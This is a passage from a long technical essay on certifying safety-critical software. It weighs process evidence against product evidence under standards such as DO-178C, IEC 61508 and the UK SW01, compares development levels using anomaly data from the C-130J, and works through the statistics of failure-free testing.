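The group also tried to write criteria for judging whether a product has these properties. Case studies in 2018 exposed deficiencies in that approach, so the group published the properties without the criteria, and applicants must argue that their product has the properties. Daw and Holloway (2025) explain in *From Skepticism to Understanding* that under existing standards, applicants negotiate with the authorities over how to meet agreed objectives. With the Overarching Properties, applicants must also propose and justify the objectives. Daw and Holloway recommend this for new technology, but accept that fixed objectives work well for mature technology.

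The properties describe the product, but applicants do not have to rely only on product evidence. Daw and Holloway say that applicants can also show correctness through a development process that systematically ensures it. In every case, applicants must define in advance a process for ensuring that the product has the properties, follow it, and control changes to their documents and software.

The Overarching Properties are still a proposal. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) report that the FAA and NASA are considering them as the basis for an alternative way to approve software that existing standards cannot cover. The trial system in the report is hypothetical and uses neural networks to line up an aircraft with the runway after touchdown. The FAA sponsored the report, but the report does not represent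 FAA policy.

### Objections

Developers who are free to choose their evidence may choose whatever is cheapest or makes their product look best. The National Research Council committee relies on expertise to prevent this, but admits that the necessary skills are probably scarce. Weaver and colleagues' rule requires at least two independent items of evidence, but both could be weak.

Experts also lack an agreed way to judge the evidence. In 2007, a consortium of researchers, companies and regulators named four main obstacles to better software certification, including the lack of a clear definition of evidence and of how to evaluate it. Wassyng and colleagues, who helped found the consortium, think the most important obstacle is that no theory explains how to combine the coverage of different techniques. For the shutdown function, nobody can calculate how many tests the proof makes unnecessary.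 DO-178C does not solve this problem either, but it gives every developer the same objectives to meet.

An argument written for a single system can also be hard to review. The committee suggests that reviewing a case should cost at most a tenth as much as constructing it. Jackson adds that an outsider should be able to check the case without expert knowledge of the system and without filling gaps in the argument. Darlington's twenty binders show how demanding a review can be, although the tables in the redesign made the reviewers' work easier. The discredited safety case for the Nimrod was also an argument about a single system.

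The committee accepts that developers may not always be able to produce a strong enough case at a reasonable cost. They may then have to simplify the system or accept a weaker claim, and some systems may be impossible to build with current technology. This is a serious practical drawback, but a process standard requires less evidence about the product without removing the uncertainty.

Developers also need process evidence. The committee says that a case will inevitably cite the development process, for instance to show that the software in use is the software that engineers tested. Jackson describes an electronic voting system that officials certified for an election in 2003, but the voting booths contained a different version.

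Burdensome processes seem to go with more dependable software, even though there is little compelling evidence that the required activities achieve their aims. Jackson also suggests a reason for this, which is that companies with strict processes tend to attract and reward careful, risk-averse people. If so, an assessor can learn something from a company's process even when the individual steps are of little use. Jackson concludes that certification based entirely on the product makes no more sense than certification based entirely on the process.

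Wassyng and colleagues would give the process a smaller role. They suggest that certifiers agree on a standard set of documents, then judge those documents and the program without considering the quality of the process the developers actually followed. The certifiers would still need version records to connect the documents with the delivered program.

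## The case for using process evidence to support product evidence

Certifiers use version records to show that product evidence is trustworthy. Habli and colleagues would use process evidence in general the same way, and would use the product evidence to support the safety claim.

Kelly (2014) observes in *Software Certification* that some engineers consider compliance with a standard sufficient, while others write a safety argument but ignore the experience that standards contain. Kelly thinks it sensible to combine the two approaches.

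### The inductive gap

The shutdown function could fail on more than one demand in 1,000 even if its developers did everything that IEC 61508 recommends for SIL 3. The recommended techniques may miss some kinds of fault, the developers may have applied them badly, or an undetected fault may happen to cause frequent failures. This is the inductive gap that Habli and colleagues describe. Safety arguments are rarely deductive. Most are inductive, so true premises make the conclusion more probable but don't guarantee it.

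The gap causes trouble when software engineers report to the engineers responsible for the whole plant. The plant engineers asked for a function that fails at most once in 1,000 demands. The software engineers reply that they followed the process for SIL 3, which does little to help anyone calculate the plant's risk.

Habli and colleagues would therefore put an argument about the product between the process evidence and the claim. The developers use process evidence to show that they ran the tests properly, then use the test results to support the claim about the shutdown function. The inference from good work to trustworthy results is much easier to defend than the inference from good work to a low failure rate. An assessor can also check it, for instance by comparing version numbers or repeating some of the tests.

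The gap narrows but does not close. Statistics can link a large number of failure-free tests to a pfd, but no agreed formula does the same for a design review or code analysis. For such evidence, Habli and colleagues ask for assurance commensurate with the required failure rate, and accept that this judgement is subjective. They want developers to write down their reasoning so that an assessor can challenge it.

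### An argument built on one test result

Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, suggest three questions about any item of evidence. Can this type of evidence support the claim? Can this particular item support it? Can an assessor trust the item? A code review, for example, cannot directly demonstrate that a program responds within two seconds, however much backing evidence there is about the reviewers.

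The claim for the shutdown function is that the heating stops within two seconds of two sensors reading 150 bar or more, with at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The testers simulate 3,000 emergencies and record no failures, enough to support the claim at 95% confidence.

The developers then give four reasons for trusting the result:

- Version records show that the testers ran the program now installed at the plant.
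- The testers chose the emergencies to match the mix that engineers expect at the plant.
- The testers counted a test as passed only if the heating stopped within two seconds.
- None of the testers had helped to design the function.

Without the version records, the developers can claim only that some version of the program met the target. Even a one-line difference in the installed version could make it fail on every demand. The developers could restore the claim by showing that the installed file is identical to the tested one, or by analysing every difference and showing that none affects the shutdown.

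The mix of emergencies matters just as much. Suppose all three sensors worked in every simulated emergency, but one is out of order in 5% of real emergencies. The tests then provide no evidence about that 5%. In the worst case, the program fails in all of these emergencies, so its pfd is at least 0.05, fifty times the target.

A wrong pass criterion can make the result almost worthless. Suppose the test equipment recorded a pass whenever the program sent its command within two seconds, without checking whether the heating had stopped. If a slow switch kept the heating on for three seconds, the pressure could reach 155 + (3 × 10) + 20 = 205 bar, which is more than the 200 bar the vessel can withstand. The function could miss the two-second limit on every demand and still pass all 3,000 tests.

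If the designers ran the tests themselves, the effect on the claim is less definite. The results may be sound, but the test cases or the pass criterion are more likely to contain a mistake. A designer who assumed that broken sensors always read zero may never simulate one that sticks at 100 bar. Nobody can calculate how much confidence to subtract for this, but an outsider could review the test cases.

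Hawkins and Kelly look for such weaknesses with guide words, a technique borrowed from the study of hazards in chemical plants. They apply each word to something the testing depends on. For example, applying "less" to the people suggests testers who lack the necessary skills, and applying "other than" to the test cases suggests test cases that define the correct output wrongly. They report encouraging results from case studies, but planned further validation.

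The four facts give reason to trust the test result, but they don't let it support a stronger claim. Even with better version records or more independent testers, supporting a pfd of 10⁻⁴ at the same confidence would take about 30,000 tests instead of 3,000.

Backing evidence can also be wrong. Someone may record the wrong version number, and an auditor may overlook the mistake. Hawkins and Kelly accept that claims about the testing need evidence of their own, such as audit results. An assessor has to decide when to stop asking for more evidence, so this approach depends on expert judgement too.

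### Direct and backing evidence in SW01

The British air traffic control standard SW01, part of the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA)'s *Air Traffic Services Safety Requirements* (2019), calls for a similar combination of evidence. The document is still in force, and the CAA's *Addition of SSR A7400 as a Special Purpose Code* (2026) amended its section on radar displays. But SW01 still refers to the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 482/2008* (2008), which a 2017 regulation repealed.

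Under SW01, a service provider must present arguments and evidence for five things:

- The safety requirements for the software are right.
- The software meets them.
- The provider can trace each requirement to the level of design at which it shows that the software meets the requirement.
- Other software does not interfere with the safety functions.
- All the evidence comes from a known version of the program.

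These objectives are mandatory. The CAA also gives detailed guidance on meeting them, but providers may agree a different method with the regulator.

The guidance calls for both direct and backing evidence for every claim. This distinction differs from the one between product and process evidence. In one of the CAA's examples, the claim is that the test results apply to a known version of the code. The direct evidence is a system of unique version numbers, and the backing evidence includes an audit of those numbers. Version numbers are process evidence, but they are direct evidence here because the claim is about the version.

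The amount of evidence a provider needs depends on the assurance evidence level (AEL), which runs from 1 to 5. If failing to meet a requirement could cause an accident, the requirement starts at AEL 5. If a separate, redundant channel also meets the requirement, the level can fall to AEL 3. At AEL 1, a competent organisation can state that it chose its tests according to good practice. At higher levels, it must justify and document its choices. Up to AEL 3, the test environment may differ from the operational one if the provider assesses how the differences affect the results. At AEL 4 and 5, the provider must test a configuration identical to the operational system.

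From AEL 3 upwards, the guidance expects providers to rely mainly on analysis to show that the software functions correctly, with testing as a second argument. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) gives two reasons for wanting a second argument where failure would have severe consequences. First, one kind of evidence may not be enough, since reliability tests, for example, are convincing only up to an average of about 100,000 hours between failures. Second, longer and more rigorous arguments give people more opportunities to miss something.

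### When process evidence does more than backing

Penny and colleagues, who include CAA staff, thought regulators should also consider the circumstances of a project. A project under stress, with inexperienced contractors and a long chain of subcontracts, would get closer scrutiny than one in which an experienced contractor was building a small system much like an earlier success. Penny and colleagues could not find an acceptable way to write this into SW01.

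Such facts affect confidence in the program as well as in its tests. People working under stress are more likely to introduce faults and to overlook them. Habli and colleagues accept that flaws in the process can spread into the software, which makes it hard to limit process evidence to a supporting role. SW01 does not limit it completely to that role. To show that software is reliable, a provider may use an analysis of both the process and the product to argue that few faults remain, and may cite the fault density of similar projects.

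The role of process evidence also affects which development work companies do. Habli and colleagues want developers to take the most care over the evidence that matters most to the safety argument, instead of following the same prescribed process for every function at a given level. This could save much useless work. But even members of the committee that wrote DO-178C disagreed about why the standard's objectives were necessary. A company that kept only the activities it could explain might therefore drop some that prevent faults for reasons nobody has identified.

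Developers can still produce much of the evidence by following existing standards. The CAA suggests that IEC 61508 and DO-178B may be effective ways to do this, and Habli and colleagues value such standards as guidance on doing the work well. But developers would have to explain how the evidence supports each safety claim.

### The nuclear regulator's two legs

ONR's two-part case for nuclear software has a different structure. *Regulatory expectations for justification of COTS devices in the UK* (Parkes, 2022) calls it a "multi-legged approach". The first part, production excellence, covers all the work from the first specification to the commissioned system. In the second, independent confidence building, people outside production assess the software with different methods. ONR reissued its guide in 2023 without technical changes and scheduled the next major review for December 2026.

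Unlike backing evidence, a second leg is a separate reason to believe the claim. If the version records for the shutdown tests are wrong, the test results lose their value. But if the supplier's design reviews are poor, an independent team's analysis of the installed program may still be sound.

At Sizewell B, the safety case for the primary protection system combined evidence about the quality of production with testing and extensive analysis of the finished software. It was still very difficult to convince the regulator that the system met its reliability target, even though the target was modest.

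### Do two legs add up?

Engineers sometimes install two differently designed systems so that one can act if the other fails. Bloomfield and Littlewood's *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* examines whether diverse arguments can increase confidence in a similar way.

Suppose an assessor thinks that each leg has a 5% chance of being unsound. If these chances were independent, the chance that both legs were unsound would be 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or one in 400. But both legs for the shutdown function may assume that the pressure rises by at most 10 bar per second. Say there is a 2% chance that this assumption is false, which would make both legs unsound. If it is true, each leg has a 3% chance of being unsound for reasons of its own. Each leg taken alone still has about a 5% chance of being unsound, but the chance that both are is now

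0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03² ≈ 0.021,

or about one in 48. Adding more legs that share the assumption could never bring the figure below 2%.

*The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) analyses a two-legged argument for a claimed probability of failure on demand (pfd) in an idealised safety system. The first leg is statistical testing, and the second is verification, which checks the program against its specification. Littlewood and Wright represent the argument as a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of each statement depends on the others. In one plausible example, adding the second leg cuts the remaining doubt about the claim to a third of its previous level. But in some cases they find that adding the second leg reduces confidence in the claim, even when its evidence is entirely favourable.

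An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 2,000 projects each build a shutdown function, and half produce a safe one. In a tenth of the projects, the written time limit is too long to protect the vessel, and the testers and analysts rely on it. Every function in those projects passes the tests and the analysis because the limit is easy to meet.

In the other projects, the time limit is right. All the safe functions and 5% of the unsafe ones pass the tests. The analysis is difficult, so the analysts approve only half of the safe functions. They also wrongly approve a fifth of the unsafe ones, whether or not those passed the tests.

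| Function | Written time limit | Projects | Pass the tests | Pass the tests and the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Right | 900 | 900 | 450 |
| Safe | Too long | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Unsafe | Right | 900 | 45 | 9 |
| Unsafe | Too long | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Share that are safe | | 50% | 87% | 83% |

On its own, a successful analysis is evidence of safety, since 66% of the functions that pass it are safe, compared with 50% of all functions. But 87% of the functions that pass the tests are safe, compared with only 83% of those that also pass the analysis. The analysis succeeds most easily when the time limit is too long, so its success is also evidence of a bad limit. The limit is bad in 17% of the projects that pass the tests and in 30% of those that also pass the analysis.

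The second leg helps again if the assessor knows that the time limit is right. In projects where it is right, 95% of the functions that pass the tests are safe, and a favourable analysis raises this to 98%. An independent check of the time limit could therefore be more useful than another analysis based on the same document. Littlewood and Wright do not say how often a favourable second leg reduces confidence when experts judge real systems.

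### The questions in dispute

The three positions differ on several narrower questions:

- **Does software developed to stricter levels fail less often?** Regulators who rely on the process need this to be true. If process evidence only has to show that test results are trustworthy, the safety case depends much less on the answer.
- **How low a failure rate can testing show before a system enters service?** The less that tests can show, the more an assessor must rely on proofs, analysis or the process.
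- **When does a good service history support a claim about a new version or a new use?** The developers need to show that the program and its operational profile are similar enough.
- **Can confidence in the process become a probability that an assessor combines with failure-free operation?** If so, good development work can strengthen a safety claim directly. If process evidence is only backing, it cannot.
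- **How far can an assessor trust the tools and people that produce the evidence?** Even direct evidence about the product depends on them.
- **Do people mistake compliance with a standard for evidence of safety?** Critics of the process view fear that they do, while its supporters value a common minimum that every developer must meet.

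## Whether stricter development levels yield fewer failures

Regulators trust Level A software with the most critical functions because they assume its extra checks make dangerous failures rarer. Yet Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, knew of no public evidence of how many defects remain in Level A software, let alone evidence of a difference between the levels. Daniels doubted that companies would release the service records that could settle the matter, or that such records existed.

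### What a decisive study would need

Suppose researchers want to know whether industrial controllers with SIL 3 software fail less often than controllers with SIL 2 software. They need controllers that do similar work, the number of hours each one has run, and a count of the dangerous failures its software caused. Say the true rates are 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at SIL 2 and 5 × 10⁻⁸ at SIL 3. If 1,000 controllers of each kind run for ten years, each group accumulates about 88 million hours, and the researchers can expect

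88,000,000 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 44 failures at SIL 2, and

88,000,000 × 5 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 4 failures at SIL 3.

If every controller in a group runs the same program, a clear difference in failures between two groups is only a difference between two programs, one of which may happen to contain a troublesome fault. To learn about the development levels, researchers need many different programs at each level.

Airliners are much harder to study this way. A function that just meets the 10⁻⁹ target should fail on average once in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to accumulate that many hours.

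The level must also be the only important difference between the groups. Engineers may keep the most critical functions simple, and companies may give them larger budgets and their best people. SIL 3 software could then fail less often even if the methods the standard recommends had no effect. People may also investigate critical systems more thoroughly and so notice more of their failures, which would make the stricter levels look worse. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, add that one company may log every defect while another logs only those it finds after the first round of testing. The cleanest design would give the same requirements to many teams and assign each team's level at random, but it would be extremely expensive.

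In aviation, the design of the whole aircraft also hides software failures. Thomas (2018) points out in *A small taste of what we're up against* that manufacturers invest heavily in aircraft that can survive the failure of individual systems, partly because a hull loss can threaten their existence. Pilots also keep some failures from causing hull losses. In 2005, a unit that supplies air and motion data failed on a Boeing 777 near Perth and upset the aircraft in flight, but the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels worries that aviation has relied less on its automation than people suppose. The lack of hull losses therefore does not measure how often software fails.

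### Failure rates without levels

Habli and colleagues quote two British safety specialists who questioned the idea behind the levels. Redmill (2000) wrote that the processes for each SIL are "the result of value judgements" about what is needed to reasonably claim that the SIL has been met. McDermid (2001) concluded that the evidence did not support the assumption that processes for higher SILs and DALs produce software with lower failure rates.

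Both of them showed that the levels in the standards did not come from measured failure rates. Neither showed that the levels make no difference, because experts can make good value judgements without such data, and McDermid acknowledged that the assessment was not conclusive.

One source of failure rate estimates is *Avionics software problem occurrence rates* (Shooman, 1996). According to Habli and colleagues, its case studies of operating data suggest that avionics software can achieve fewer than 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, which meets or exceeds the SIL 3 requirement. This low rate is evidence that a stricter level reduces failures only if there is a comparable figure for similar software developed at a lower level.

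Rushby's estimate, around 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse, is less favourable. It rests on one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents that involved software, including the one near Perth. (Rushby also uses the figure to estimate how likely Level A software is to be free of dangerous faults.)

This method can make software look worse than it is, because it starts from the programs that failed. If 100 different programs each ran for 10 million hours with one failure among them, the failed program's record alone would give an estimated rate of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. The record of all 100 would give 10⁻⁹, because they ran for a billion hours in total. The method can also make software look better than it is, because investigators may never hear of a failure if a backup system takes over smoothly. Rushby's figure does not distinguish between development levels.

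The incident reports are more informative about the causes. Rushby finds that essentially all failures of flight software come from improper requirements and none from programming errors. This could mean DO-178B's checks on the code are very effective. But the extra tests and independent checks at Level A will not help much if the requirements are wrong, as they were for the A320 at Warsaw.

A study that counted every failure might find no difference between Levels A and B, even if the extra work at Level A removed every remaining programming error. Researchers must first decide whether they are testing the effect of a stricter level on software correctness or on aircraft safety. Graydon and Holloway consider this distinction crucial.

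### German's comparison of Levels A and B

The best-known comparison of the levels used counts of anomalies in code instead of failures in service. In the 1990s, Britain was about to take delivery of the C-130J Hercules, a military transport aircraft with many safety-critical software systems. Outside analysts assessed this software by static analysis, examining the programs without running them (Granville and Harrison, 1998). For example, an analyst can trace every path through the code to check that the program never uses a variable before giving it a value.

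In 2003, Andy German reported results from this kind of work in CrossTalk, a US magazine about defence software. He led a group at the defence company QinetiQ that advised the Ministry of Defence. The programs ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines of code, and their jobs included controlling the engines, flight controls and anti-skid brakes.

German reported no discernible difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B code. At both levels, the analysts also found surprising amounts of dead code, which the program never uses. MC/DC testing, which only Level A requires, is partly meant to expose such code. German concluded that even the most extensive testing does not remove the anomalies that static analysis finds, so developers should use both.

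The differences between programming languages were much larger. The table shows the number of anomalies per thousand lines of code.

| Language | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | 26 to 167 | 12.5 (automatically generated code) |
| Pascal | 167 | 50 | 50 |
| PLM | – | 20 | – |
| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 (automatically generated code) |
| Lucol | – | 12.5 | – |
| SPARK | – | 4 | – |

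SPARK is a restricted form of Ada that makes programs easier to analyse and prove correct. Its rate was 125 times lower than that of the worst C program.

Most anomalies were harmless, but about 1% had safety implications. If that percentage applied to both SPARK and the worst C program, which German does not say, there would be one such anomaly in every 25,000 lines of SPARK and one in every 200 lines of the C program.

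German gives no separate anomaly rates for the two levels and does not say how many programs were at each. If more of the Level A programs were in C and more of the Level B programs were in Ada, the difference in language could also have hidden a real improvement from the stricter level.

### Daniels's reply

In 2019, Thomas cited the analysis on a mailing list for safety engineers as evidence that software can still have a very high defect density after MC/DC testing. Daniels (2019) replied in *Thorough Test Suite?* that the analysis could not support this conclusion, because time pressure had forced the analysts to examine the code before its developers had tested it.

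Daniels had led one of the analysis teams. By this account, Lloyd's Register and a company called Aerosystems each analysed about half of the software in around 1996. They looked only at Level A and Level B code, since analysing everything on the aircraft would have cost too much. Most of this code had not yet gone through the verification that DO-178B requires. The analysts recorded every anomaly they found, in about seven categories ranging from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in documents.

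Daniels analysed the worst C program. Its design did not match its requirements, and its code did not match its design. The supplier had never developed safety-critical software before and had used a single contractor to write the code. The designated engineering representative rejected the program, and Lockheed, which built the aircraft, replaced it with another supplier's product. The figure of 500 anomalies per thousand lines therefore comes from a program that the approval process kept off the aircraft.

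Daniels's account calls for some caution because Daniels was recalling work from more than 20 years earlier, works in the aviation software verification business, and accepts that some of the programs may already have been fully verified. Daniels also quoted German's finding on the two levels in 2014 without raising the objection, though Daniels reports having contested it on an older mailing list. German did not respond when Daniels got in touch. Still, the account is first-hand and specific, and Thomas wrote that if the data were as poor as Daniels said, the article seemed grossly misleading.

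If Daniels is right, German's comparison is almost no evidence against Level A. The two levels differ mainly in how developers test and check the code after writing it. Before that work begins, Level A and Level B code should look much the same, whether or not that work is effective. The comparison does count slightly against the idea that developers write cleaner code from the start when they know it must meet Level A.

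The finding about languages holds up better. Daniels agrees that the average Ada program had fewer anomalies than the average C program, that the SPARK program had fewer still, and that automatically generated code was better than handwritten code. But there was only one SPARK program, and its developers had also specified it in mathematical tables and verified it with proof tools, so the language may not fully explain its lower anomaly count. Ellims (2019), in *Thorough Test Suite?*, asks whether the people writing Ada were simply better programmers.

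### Why faults per line do not give failures per hour

Even accurate fault counts for finished Level A and Level B software would not show which fails less often. In *Taking Software Seriously*, Ladkin (2005) reports that developers who follow good practice deliver fewer than one defect per thousand lines. The company Praxis achieved 0.22 per thousand, or about six defects, in a 27,000-line program that advises on landing helicopters on ships. That count does not show how often the defects cause failures.

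Edward Adams analysed design errors that IBM's customers reported between 1975 and 1980, and found that faults vary enormously in how often they cause failures. According to Ladkin, a third of the reports concerned faults that should each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation.

Suppose one program contains 100 faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years. Together they cause a failure about once in 50 years. A second program contains only one fault, but that fault causes a failure once a month, so the program fails about 600 times as often as the first.

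A third of the faults in a system need not cause a third of its failures. If three faults cause failures at rates of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, the rarest causes only about one failure in 50,000. Ladkin argues that no practical amount of statistical testing will find faults as rare as those in Adams's data. His conclusion that testing can find the faults behind at most two-thirds of failures confuses the share of faults with the share of failures.

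If the additional checks at Level A removed half the faults that remain at Level B, the failure rate might fall to almost nothing or hardly change, depending on which half they removed. Realistic testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later checks may remove many faults without reducing the failure rate much.

Rare faults can matter a great deal when a failure would be catastrophic. A fault that causes one failure in 5,000 years has a failure rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, more than 20 times the aviation target. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, it would cause a failure about once every 15 years.

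Engineers can sometimes work out how often a particular fault will cause trouble. Stroud (2026), in *Experience with static analysis*, does this for a mature, widely used process automation system. A static analysis tool produced 2,462 findings in the software of the system's input and output modules. Only eight significant findings remained after human review, or 0.07 per thousand lines of code.

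Stroud's worked example is a faulty timer. The processor can copy only half of the clock's value at a time. If the clock changes at the wrong moment between the two steps, the program records a starting time about 65 seconds too late. The dangerous moment lasts 100 nanoseconds and comes once every 65.5 seconds, so the chance of hitting it on any one reading is

0.0000001 ÷ 65.5 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁹.

A program that reads the clock once a second will encounter the problem about once in 21 years, so a plant with 60 of these devices will encounter it about every four months.

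If the wrong time always caused a dangerous failure, the rate for one device would be about 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is acceptable at SIL 1 but too high for SIL 2. If the wrong time only spoiled a log entry, the same fault would have no effect on safety, though the fault density would still be 0.07 per thousand lines.

### Proposals for testing the standards

Graydon and Holloway, both at NASA, organised a workshop in 2014 on how to find out whether software safety standards work. They first had to ask what "work" means. A standard might reduce the uncertainty in a claim about the software, or it might prevent particular mistakes. It might also help developers learn good practice, keep incompetent developers out of the business, or give certifiers the power to demand improvements and refuse approval.

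A standard may improve how teams work or keep out poor suppliers, and these effects call for different studies. Several participants thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software if the standards disappeared. A comparison of such teams might find that the standard made no difference, even if it prevented accidents by keeping out suppliers like the one that wrote the worst C program on the Hercules.

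McDermid proposed testing the levels directly by going through reports of bugs, incidents and accidents to see whether software at higher levels contains fewer dangerous faults. Graydon and Holloway class this as a test of a necessary condition. If software at higher levels did not contain fewer, there would be little reason to grade the development work as the standards do. Researchers who did find fewer would still have to rule out other explanations, such as simpler programs or larger budgets.

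Researchers would need data that companies prefer to keep private. They may fear that competitors will copy their methods or that someone will use the records against them in court. Ladkin (2025), in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, mentions a company whose software-based sensors have worked in industrial plants for well over a decade without a known software error. This operating record is useful evidence about the sensors, but it is not public. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a trusted intermediary could collect such records, remove the companies' names and pass the data to researchers.

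Experiments would not require company records and would give researchers more control. But it is hard to recruit enough professional engineers, and students may not perform like professionals. Graydon and Holloway suggest that companies let employees volunteer as subjects during working hours, much as companies let them review technical papers.

Daniels proposes an experiment on existing open-source software, such as OpenSSL, which many programs use to encrypt their communications. One team would verify the software to Level D. A second team would verify it to Level C, then do the additional work for Level B and finally for Level A. Researchers would compare the number of defects found at each stage with the effort that stage took.

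Because both teams would work on the same software, differences in simplicity between programs could not distort the result. But the Level D team might differ in skill from the other team, and the second team would know the software better by the time it reached Level A. Using several teams at each level would reduce both problems. The experiment would also not measure any effect that a strict level has on how people write software in the first place.

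Daniels's experiment would count defects, so it would not measure how much each level reduces the failure rate. Researchers could learn more by correcting the defects from each stage and measuring how often each corrected version fails on the same realistic mix of inputs. These tests could reveal a large improvement in software that fails fairly often, but not the difference between Level B's target of one failure in 10 million hours and Level A's target of one in a billion.

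## How much failure-free testing can show

The lower the failure rate developers claim, the more failure-free tests they need to support it. They can run enough tests in a few days to support a target of one failure in 1,000 demands, but they would need hundreds of thousands of years of testing to support a target of one failure in a billion hours.

### The zero-failure formula

Suppose testers simulate n emergencies for the shutdown function, choosing them at random from its operational profile. If the function's pfd is p, it handles any one emergency correctly with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, it handles all n correctly with probability

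(1 − p)ⁿ.

A function with a higher pfd is even less likely to pass them all. To have confidence C that the pfd is at most p, the testers need enough tests to bring this probability down to 1 − C:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C, which means n ≥ ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p).

For a pfd of 0.001 and 99% confidence, this gives

n ≥ ln(0.01) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 4,602.9,

so the testers need 4,603 emergencies without a failure. At 95% confidence they need 2,995, which engineers usually round to 3,000. When p is small, the number of tests is about 4.6 ÷ p at 99% confidence and 3 ÷ p at 95%. Raising the confidence is therefore fairly cheap, but a pfd ten times lower takes ten times as many tests.

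The engineers can run 4,603 tests in just over three days if they simulate one emergency a minute. They would need 460 years to see that many real emergencies if ten occurred a year.

The formula applies only if no test fails. If one test fails and the developers leave the program as it is, they need about 6,640 tests in all to support the same claim. In practice they will fix the fault, which creates a new program, so they must start counting again from zero. Daniels and Tudor compare a program that runs for 10,000 hours without failing with one that fails ten times in 10,000 hours and gets ten repairs. Neither program has any known faults at the end, but Daniels and Tudor would expect the second to keep failing because of other faults.

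### One failure in a billion hours

If software fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour at 99% confidence therefore takes

t ≥ 4.6 ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 4.6 billion hours,

or about 525,000 years on one computer. A thousand computers would still need 525 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli give a figure of 114,155 years for what looks like the same problem. Their target is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is ten times stricter. They also assume that ten copies run at once, which makes the test ten times shorter, so these two differences cancel out. But 114,155 years is the average wait for the first failure, and 99% confidence requires 4.6 times as long without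 any failure. If the ten copies ran for 114,155 years without failing, that would support the target at only 63% confidence.

Butler and Finelli also examined whether testers could save time by running tests faster than real time. This works for very slow systems. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure falls to 16 days. But a flight control system processes ten or more inputs a second, so its tests can't run much faster than real time. Testers must also check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program.

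Developers could also extrapolate from the faults they have already found. As they repair a program, its failure rate falls, and a curve fitted to the results can predict the rate after further repairs. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but the testers would wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd fault to cause a failure. For the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

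### The table in IEC 61508

Annex D of the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508-7 lists how much failure-free experience a developer needs for each safety integrity level (SIL). The numbers below come from the 2000 edition (IEC, 2000).

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Demands, 95% confidence | Demands, 99% confidence | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours, 95% confidence | Hours, 99% confidence |
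|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million | 460 million |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 | 4,600 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million | 46 million |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 | 460 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million | 4.6 million |

In Daniels and Tudor's copy, the last entry is 460,000 hours instead of 4.6 million. This cannot be right, because 99% confidence would then require fewer failure-free hours than 95%.

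In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, Littlewood and Strigini (2022) object that the table presents two-sided confidence intervals, although users only want to know that the failure probability is below some limit. But the numbers are correct for a single upper limit. A two-sided interval at 95% confidence would require about 3,700 demands at SIL 2, not 3,000.

The table lists more failure-free demands than the SILs require. Any pfd below 10⁻² meets SIL 2, and 300 failure-free demands would support a pfd of 10⁻² at 95% confidence. The annex lists 3,000 because it uses the best pfd in the SIL 2 range, 10⁻³. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) avoids the problem by listing the evidence for each failure probability instead of each SIL.

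They wrote their paper to replace the annex, which Littlewood's *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* (2015) called "messy and incoherent". Assessors had told Ladkin about developers who simply looked up their operating hours in the table and concluded that their software was good enough for some SIL. The draft third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), has a rewritten annex with a section on the difficulties of statistical modelling. The titles of its tables also refer to failure probabilities instead of SILs.

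### Why prior confidence matters

A confidence of 99% means that a function that misses the target would have had at most a 1% chance of passing every test. This is different from the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on the assessor's prior confidence, the probability the assessor gave the claim before the tests.

Suppose there are 10,000 shutdown functions, of which 100 never fail and 9,900 have a probability of failure on demand just above 0.001. If each function is tested 4,603 times, all 100 that never fail will pass every test, but so will about 99 of the others. A function that passes every test therefore has only about an even chance of being one that never fails.

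Tests are more informative when the bad functions are much worse than the target. An assessor who considers every pfd between 0 and 1 equally likely initially sees a 0.1% chance that it is 0.001 or lower. After 4,603 tests without a failure, that chance rises to 99%.

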